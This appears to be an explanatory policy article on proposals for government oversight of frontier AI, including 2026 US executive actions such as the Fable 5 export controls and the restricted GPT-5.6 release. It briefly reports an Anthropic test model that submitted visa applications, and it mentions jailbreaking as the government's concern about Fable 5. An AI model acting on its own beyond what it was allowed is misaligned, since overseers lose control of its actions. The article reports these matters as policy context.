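# A Government Agency to Steer AI Development: Proposed Models and Institutional Design

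## What it means for a government to steer AI development

Steering AI development means using public power to shape which frontier models companies may build, test and release, how they build them, how fast, and on what conditions anyone may use them. Proposals for a government agency would give a public body a say in these decisions. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

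Proposed designs differ widely. Some rely on informal pressure from the executive branch, others on licenses or on private examiners supervised by the government. Bolder designs would station officials inside AI companies, put a developer under public ownership, or give the job to an international agency. Many people think no such body should exist. Knowing roughly how a company makes a frontier model helps in following this dispute, because a government can step in at several points, and the point it chooses largely determines what it can learn and prevent.

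### From data center to public release

Imagine a company, Larkfield, that is making a model called Heron. Larkfield first rents a data center for computing power. Its chips could together perform 10^21 arithmetic operations a second if they never idled. Larkfield then pre-trains Heron, using software that feeds it a vast body of text and adjusts its weights until it predicts the next word well. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the run takes 2 × 10^27 operations, it would last 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days, at full speed. If the chips average a third of their peak, it would last about ten weeks.

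A government can already act at this stage. A data center of that size is hard to hide, so officials could require notice of the training run or permission for it. They could also set rules for the training data. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) describes how OpenAI, the company Altman runs, reduced the amount of erotic text in the data for GPT-4, then its most advanced model. Officials cannot yet get test results for the finished model, and even Larkfield can only estimate what Heron will be able to do.

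After pre-training, Heron can reliably do little except continue text. A second round of training shapes its behavior. People rate its answers, software grades its attempts at tasks such as programming, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Larkfield also uses this round to train Heron to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that the company's rules prohibited. A government could set what a model must refuse and how reliably. But repeating this round costs a developer far less than pre-training, so a check on one version soon goes out of date.

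The next step is evaluation, which uses structured tests to find out what Heron can do and how it behaves. A tester might give it a copy of a corporate network and watch whether it breaks in. Altman testified that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. OpenAI hired outside experts to probe the model for failures, and a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own. Officials could run such tests themselves or demand results from Heron's developer. They could also ask for a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that Heron is safe enough for a stated use.

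For three months before any customer has access to Heron, Larkfield uses the model to write code for its engineers and run experiments for the team designing the next model. This is internal deployment, and a law that takes effect only at sale or release does not cover it. During those months, Heron could damage computer systems or a thief could steal its weights. To monitor this stage, a government must either require the company to report on it or place an examiner at the company.

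Release is the stage that the public can see. Larkfield may offer Heron as a service on its own computers, to a small group at first. OpenAI releases its most capable models this way, partly so that it can watch for misuse and act on it. Larkfield may instead publish the weights, which would let anyone copy Heron, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. A government could approve the release, delay it, limit it to vetted customers or forbid publication of the weights. After release, it could require accident reports and order Heron's withdrawal, though a withdrawal order that works for a service hardly works at all for published weights.

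Governments have the most control over an AI model early in its development, when they know the least about it. A government can stop a training run completely, but at that point it knows almost nothing about the model the run would produce. A year after release, it knows a great deal about the model, but there may be little it can still prevent.

### Six powers

An agency can hold more or less power at each of these points. Six powers recur in the proposals, and each one listed below moves more of the decision from the company to the state than the one before it.

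1. *Demand information.* Larkfield must tell the agency that it is training Heron, what its tests found and what went wrong afterward. Under New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 state law on frontier models, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by a Washington think tank. Disclosure can be light or heavy. A few outside experts might get a cursory look years later, or the public might get everything at once.

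2. *Set safety standards.* The agency states what a model or developer must achieve. The lawyer Andrew Tutt, in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), offered a sample standard for self-driving cars: with 95% statistical confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, which he based on the 2012 road record. Heron does thousands of different jobs, and nobody has an equally natural unit for it.

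3. *Test.* Government staff examine the model themselves. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards from them, a practice that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts with the testing of AI. Two bodies do the nearest thing for frontier models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, which since October 2026 has had a new name, CAISSI. The UK AI Security Institute is its British counterpart.

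4. *Permit or forbid.* Training, using or releasing Heron becomes unlawful without a license. A license can carry conditions. In Tutt's example, an agency approves a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and any other use of it risks a penalty.

5. *Set the pace.* Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. A license concerns one model. A pace limit could hold Heron back even if it passed every test, for instance by requiring a wait of some months between one model and a much stronger one, or by capping the yearly growth of training runs.

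6. *Own the developer.* The state buys Larkfield, or builds a laboratory of its own, and makes the decisions about Heron as the proprietor.

An agency need not collect these in sequence. It could issue licenses on the strength of a company's own tests. It could also test without any authority to act on the results, and that is roughly CAISI's position: NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, describes voluntary agreements with developers and voluntary standards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent body.)

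### Uses of AI, and help for the industry

Most rules that now affect AI govern how it is used. If an employer screens job applicants with Heron, employment law applies to the employer. A bank that uses Heron to decide on loans answers to credit regulators, and a hospital that uses it answers to medical regulators. Tutt gives a sample rule of this kind: the applicants whom a screening algorithm favors must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. Such a rule covers one decision in one trade. It does not address whether Larkfield should have trained Heron at all, or what to do about an attacker who uses Heron to break into a power company and has no license that a regulator could revoke. Steering places conditions on the model and its maker, however the model is later used.

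Promoting the AI industry is also different from steering it. A government promotes AI when it funds research, speeds up permits for data centers or argues against other countries' rules. These measures affect how fast companies build, but they don't let an official tell Larkfield to stop. One office can have both jobs. NIST assigns the center to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

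### The argument for steering

The case for steering begins with the harm AI can do to people who neither buy nor sell it. If Heron helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer. Economists call such harm an externality. The seller and the buyer leave it out of their bargain, so they accept more risk than they would if they bore all of it. The harms at issue are large. According to a CSIS comparison, US state bills on frontier models set the threshold for a catastrophe at upwards of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can't pay more compensation than it owns, so the prospect of lawsuits is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

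A second premise is that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. As a made-up example, suppose Larkfield and its one rival each choose between six months of testing and none. If both test, each earns 10. If only one tests, it earns 4 and the other earns 14. If neither tests, each earns 7. Larkfield earns more by skipping the tests whatever the rival does (14 against 10, or 7 against 4). The same is true for the rival, so both skip the tests and earn 7 instead of 10. A rule that requires both to test would leave each better off, but neither has a reason to test on its own. The premise requires only that a company gives up some earnings by being cautious, so it can be true even though OpenAI tested GPT-4 for half a year.

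The third premise is that outsiders cannot see the risks. Customers and insurers could in principle punish a careless developer, but only if they knew which developer was careless. Tutt argues that they do not, first because systems that learn from data are hard to predict and explain even for their makers. IBM's engineers could only guess why Watson, their quiz-playing program, answered "Toronto" in a category on US cities. Second, much of what the makers do know is a trade secret. Courts act only after the harm and face the same problem. If a hiring algorithm turns out to discriminate, the cause may be a bug, flawed training data or chance, and if other firms have copied and modified the code, it is unclear how much blame its first author bears.

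From these premises, advocates conclude that a public body should be able to inspect AI developers and set rules that bind all of them at once. But the premises support different powers. If the only problem were that outsiders cannot see what developers are doing, the power to demand information and run tests might be enough, since customers, insurers and courts could act on the findings. The case for standards, licenses or a limit on the pace of development depends on the race between companies. Advocates also assume, often without saying so, that an agency would judge the dangers well enough, and use its power honestly enough, to improve on what the companies would do without it.

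### From an FDA for algorithms to Claude Mythos

The law professor Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. In 2017, Tutt proposed an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines before companies may sell them. The agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, from a "white box" that follows fixed instructions to a system capable of improving itself. It would leave the great majority alone, but makers of dangerous algorithms would have to show that they were safe and effective for their intended use. Tutt's examples were mostly specific uses of algorithms, such as cars, stock trading and hiring. Because the agency would require approval only before distribution or sale, it would not have covered Larkfield's three months of internal deployment.

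The idea reached Congress after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away," as the news outlet Cheddar reported. His written testimony was looser, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements." The testimony went further than Tutt by applying the requirements to any system above a capability threshold, whatever its use, and by covering development as well as release. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, wanted the agency to review AI programs both before and after launch. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority over systems above a certain capability. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test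 for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, which covers the first four of the six powers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, later examined the question of an "FDA for AI," using Tutt's article as one of its starting points.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the mildest power, the demand for information, and did not require a license. Developers had to report to the government on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Heron would take twenty times that many. The same number appears in a provision under which cloud companies were to report when foreign customers trained large models on their machines. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), until the Commerce Secretary chose a better definition, a model counted as potentially useful for malicious hacking if its training took more than 10^26 operations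 on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days.

The order rested on the president's authority, so the next president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Altman's position had also changed. Testifying before the Senate that May, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and avoid "a silly mistake." Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. States continued to pursue AI legislation, but what they passed was weaker. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a strict bill that would have required developers to be able to shut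 their models down. California and New York then passed laws in 2025 that mainly require developers to publish their safety practices. CSIS finds that, across the states, stricter bills failed while those that matched what companies already did became law.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The administration, which had taken office opposing AI regulation, began for the first time to consider government review of models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said it was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that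 the order issued in June did not require licensing and kept review voluntary. CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release.

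## How the White House steers AI without a new agency

Between June and December 2026, the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw two frontier models, persuaded another to hold back a launch, and signed a safety accord with six companies. It did so through a voluntary testing program, export controls and private requests, without a new regulator or a licensing law. When Trump signed an order on frontier models in June, the White House posted on social media that it was not conducting AI model oversight, as Daily, Halse and colleagues noted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

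### The case for steering from the White House

The administration's own argument is mainly about speed. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the June order, the White House rejects Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and promises to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" so that the best and safest technology reaches users quickly. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected it because he thought it would stifle innovation, and signed a version with 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by a legal institute critical of the administration. The executive branch can also step in quickly because it already controls exports and federal contracts, while a new agency would first need a statute,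 a budget and staff.

A second argument is that the government's hacking experts work mostly in its intelligence agencies, and officials took up the review of models because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws. A columnist at the news outlet Semafor partly defends the administration on this ground, arguing that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so the practical use of early access is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help it attack and defend computer networks, and it would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

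Officials can also change an informal system without going back to Congress, an advantage the fact sheet does not mention. Biden's order identified powerful models by the number of operations used in training. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy lists the ways such a threshold goes out of date. Developers can stay just under it, better algorithms get more from the same computing power, and a little additional training can give a model new abilities without crossing it. Trump's order relies on a test of what a model can do, and the government can revise that test as models improve. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order.

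### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 2, Trump signed the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up a review. They were to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the NSA's director would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The developer of a covered model could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," early users whom the government would help select. The order sets no timetable for public release. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

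Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular firm that it needs an export license for a particular product. The government had never before applied export controls to AI models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

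Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. The rule was about foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the trade outlet GovConWire explains.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous Fable 5 was. The government was concerned about jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A senior official told Fox Business that the company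 had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. A third party could test Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5. But the government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so the only detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose.

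The government relented in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the letter, on July 1. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5." But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy him.

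The episode supports the claim that the executive branch can act fast. Few regulators could have removed Fable 5 from the market in an evening, which would have mattered if the model had been as dangerous as officials feared. The speed also had a downside for people outside the dispute. De Mooy points out that banks, universities and health systems, which build on these models, learned without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier.

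### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government restricted the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month and was prepared to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). GPT-5.6 launched on those terms on June 26. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news." OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release.

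The government cleared that release on July 8, and the public got access the next day. Officials had delayed the open launch by 13 days with only a request.

Officials finished the testing framework on August 1, the order's deadline, and decided not to publish it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft in late July. Coleman (2026) reports in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the White House's cyber office then explained the final version to a group of companies and said it would exclude open models, which anyone can download. A government would find these models the hardest to withdraw. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only companies that take part can see the framework's details.

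The public has lost another source of information. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its assessments of models. On September 1, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's legal basis for the program. The group complains that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products, and to whom, without supervision by Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

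### The Super Intelligence Force

In the fall, Trump moved from individual models to the companies' general safety practices. On September 29 he signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It contained four safety commitments but no dates. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force to direct the administration's work on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would head it. Clayton is its chair, and Ferguson is a vice chair alongside Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, and Scott Kupor.

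The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. It has 120 days from then, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) describes its first steps in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber, biological and control risks. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility." No new laws or rules to back up this warning were discussed at the meeting.

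On December 3, the force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December audit requirement by signing a contract with an auditor, and could meet the January requirement for standards by adopting ones it wrote itself.

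The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding," and Trump has called it "morally binding." A company that falls behind would mostly face embarrassment and official displeasure. Official displeasure may be serious for a company that watched Anthropic lose its best models in June, but nobody can predict whether a missed audit would bring a phone call, an export letter or nothing.

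The lead on AI policy has moved repeatedly. Trump's order gave the review to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with Commerce in a consulting role, yet ten days later Commerce issued the export controls. In August, the White House cyber office presented the framework, and by October the director of national intelligence was in charge of the new force. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. This weakens the argument from expertise, because the agencies with the relevant knowledge have not always made the decisions, and CISA has less of that knowledge than it used to.

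### A license in all but name

Analysts from different political camps have concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this argument in two articles. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the center, he grants that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which the legal site Lawfare published in October, lists what outsiders did not yet know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

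On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the government had shown it was willing to cut off all foreign use of America's best models "arbitrarily and abruptly." He thought this undercut the administration's program for exporting American AI.

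The word "license" fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. The law required Anthropic to get a license, though only to serve foreigners. OpenAI did not need one, and nothing in the June order made it unlawful to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. According to an analysis in Just Security, any attempt to require permits without a statute would quickly fail in court. The analysts' claim therefore depends on how much refusing would have harmed OpenAI. Conner argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic, and De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, but the company publicly objected to the process while submitting to it, which suggests that it did not feel free to refuse.

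A formal license would at least come with rules. Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the previous section, would have trouble predicting whether the NSA will designate its planned release, Heron, as a covered model, because the benchmark is classified. De Mooy argues that this much secrecy is unnecessary. For decades, export rules have included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

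Larkfield can't set a firm launch date either. The order allows "up to" 30 days but doesn't specify when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens if the testers haven't finished. De Mooy would allow release by default when the period ends, unless the government cites a legal power to prevent it and gives its reasons. Larkfield also can't tell its customers who will get Heron first. By August, the government's approved list had about 100 organizations but no published criteria for inclusion.

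If officials object to Heron, the order gives Larkfield no way to appeal. Like most executive orders, it states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Larkfield could still sue under other laws, but it might have to challenge the decision without ever having seen the reasons for it. In June, before the framework existed, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS repeated. Participating companies may since have learned more about how it works, but their customers, smaller competitors and most of the public have not.

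### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Critics of this discretion also distrust the people who hold it, and many cite an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Michael, now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, argued that the military might come to depend on a model and then find in an emergency that the company's terms prohibited the use it needed. Anthropic replied that AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons and that no law yet governed its use in mass surveillance.

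In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions, the department designated it a "supply chain risk." A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration has defended the designation in court.

When Commerce moved against Fable 5 four months later, some observers suspected another round of punishment, which allies of the administration denied. The evidence is mixed. Axios reported that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, so officials had at least one complaint that didn't come from the Pentagon. They also restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks, although OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified work with the Defense Department. A real fear of hacking explains both facts better than a grudge does. But officials made a request of OpenAI, whereas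 they sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties. Either hostility or Anthropic's earlier refusal to withdraw the model could explain the difference. Because the government gave no public reasons, it can't easily show that it acted in good faith, even if it did.

Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too, but he objects to what else the same power would allow. A president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival his family had invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

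Anthropic lost 19 days of business on its two best models, but it still wants the government to keep the power to block unsafe releases. It asks for a statute to make the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts." One bill now before the Senate would write pre-release approval into law.

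## The case against a steering agency

Anthropic responded to the June shutdown by asking for a clearer law. Other critics object to the power itself, however well a statute defines it. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), he calls the present mix of arbitrary decisions and a deadlocked Congress "the worst of all worlds," but he doesn't want an agency to replace it. Critics make four separate arguments against an agency, and not all of these critics are libertarians.

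### Permissionless innovation

Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may build and sell a new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict it must first make the case that it does serious harm. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, summarizes Thierer's version, in which government would enforce existing laws and help industry set voluntary standards.

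The argument starts from the harms of delay, which are hard to see. If an official clears Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, and it causes a disaster, everyone knows whom to blame. If the official holds Heron back for a year, the people it would have helped never find out, so officials tend to be too cautious. Opponents of an agency often cite nuclear power. Winter and Bullock, who do not share Thierer's conclusion, grant that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear energy could have saved. On computer security, the R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) argues that banks, hospitals and utilities remain exposed to attackers while they wait for the most powerful defensive tools. The government's 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 caused a small harm of this kind.

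Thierer also thinks officials cannot know which path is best. He sees markets as a process of discovery in which firms try rival ideas and customers reveal which ones work. He warns in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that under public ownership officials would have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support. The institute objects just as strongly to a regulator. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) opposes the bill, citing a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

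The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would accept some federal law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favors "light-touch" legislation, partly because the president would probably veto anything heavier. He calls the voluntary safety accord between the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. Cato responds that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*).

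Officials do have a bias toward caution, but companies have the opposite bias. Larkfield, Heron's developer, collects the gains from an early release, while strangers bear much of the harm. The objection about knowledge is strongest against an agency that picks technical methods, and weaker against one that sets a result, such as a maximum accident rate, and lets companies decide how to meet it. Relying on markets to find answers by trial and error also works only if society can survive the errors.

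Winter and Bullock argue this last point using the example of nuclear weapons. Someone can believe that governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear bombs. They suspect that people who would leave AI entirely to the market tacitly doubt that it will ever become as powerful as nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI does acquire military uses on that scale, some regulation is inevitable, and an unprepared government will do it badly.

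### Acting on harmful uses

A second group of critics would accept regulation of how people use AI rather than of the models themselves, because the same ability can be useful or harmful depending on who has it. Heron can write a persuasive letter for a charity or for a swindler. By Anthropic's account, the disputed "jailbreak" of Claude Fable 5 in June amounted to asking the model to find and fix flaws in code, which is routine work for people who defend software. A tester who examines only the model cannot tell how it will be used. Bank regulators, medical regulators and courts already know their own fields and can look at what somebody actually did. Thierer likewise prefers rules that apply to everyone over special control of AI.

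Liability is the part of this approach that could come closest to replacing an agency. Under negligence law, a victim must show that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, Larkfield would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Either way, the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to prevent accidents. The company, which knows its model best, chooses the precautions, so no official has to predict which ones will work.

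This works as long as the company can pay. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A safeguard that costs $60 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But Larkfield is worth only $20 billion, and its owners cannot lose more than that. Their expected loss is $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The safeguard would save them $10 million a year and cost $60 million, so they don't buy it.

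Compulsory insurance could repair the incentive. If the law made Larkfield insure against the full $200 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The discount would more than pay for the safeguard, and the insurer would also have reason to inspect the company. But a payout cannot undo deaths, and the insurer would have to price a disaster that has never happened and find out whether the safeguard works. It would also need enough money to pay the claim, and perhaps several claims at once if rival models shared a flaw. If insurers would cover only $30 billion, that amount and Larkfield's own $20 billion would put $50 billion at stake. The safeguard would then save $25 million a year, which is still less than it costs.

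Congress faced the same gap with nuclear power in 1957. It required reactor operators to buy what private insurance they could, promised public money for damages beyond that, and capped total liability. Operators also needed a federal license, so Congress did not rely on liability alone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another fix. When a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Larkfield would then pay for some of the danger while it still had money. The proposal works only if a small accident comes before the catastrophe. A jury would also have to estimate the odds of a disaster that did not occur, which is the kind of forecast that critics of an agency say officials cannot make.

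Two further gaps are harder to close with money. An attacker who uses Heron from abroad may be beyond the reach of any court, and a lawyer may struggle to prove which model the attacker used. During internal deployment, Heron has no customers whose conduct a sector regulator could examine. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) describes a Harvard Kennedy School "pre-mortem," an exercise that imagines a failure in order to prevent it, and reports its warning that companies must act now. Courts remain useful when a harm is small enough to compensate and the defendant is within reach, as is the case for many of the harms AI does today. A law could also combine developer liability with a new regulator, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

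### Making society harder to hurt

A third argument is that effort should shift from the models to resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. A hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps working backups is safer from Heron, a stolen copy of Heron and a human burglar, without having to know which one is coming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make resilience central to their program for a new research organization, STABL. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so their case does not rest on doubts about the technology. But they dispute how soon it will change society, because people and organizations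 adapt more slowly than models improve. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. Two of the three had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are.

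They therefore want a broad set of defenses, in which making models behave well is only one part. They also want to reform the institutions through which society organizes knowledge, work and government. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so they ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently. They criticize people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on legal advice from AI. CFG, a European think tank, is more concrete about resilience. It recommends AI-powered cyber defense across critical infrastructure and research on making models harder to misuse, which it thinks would also reduce the pressure for restrictive rules.

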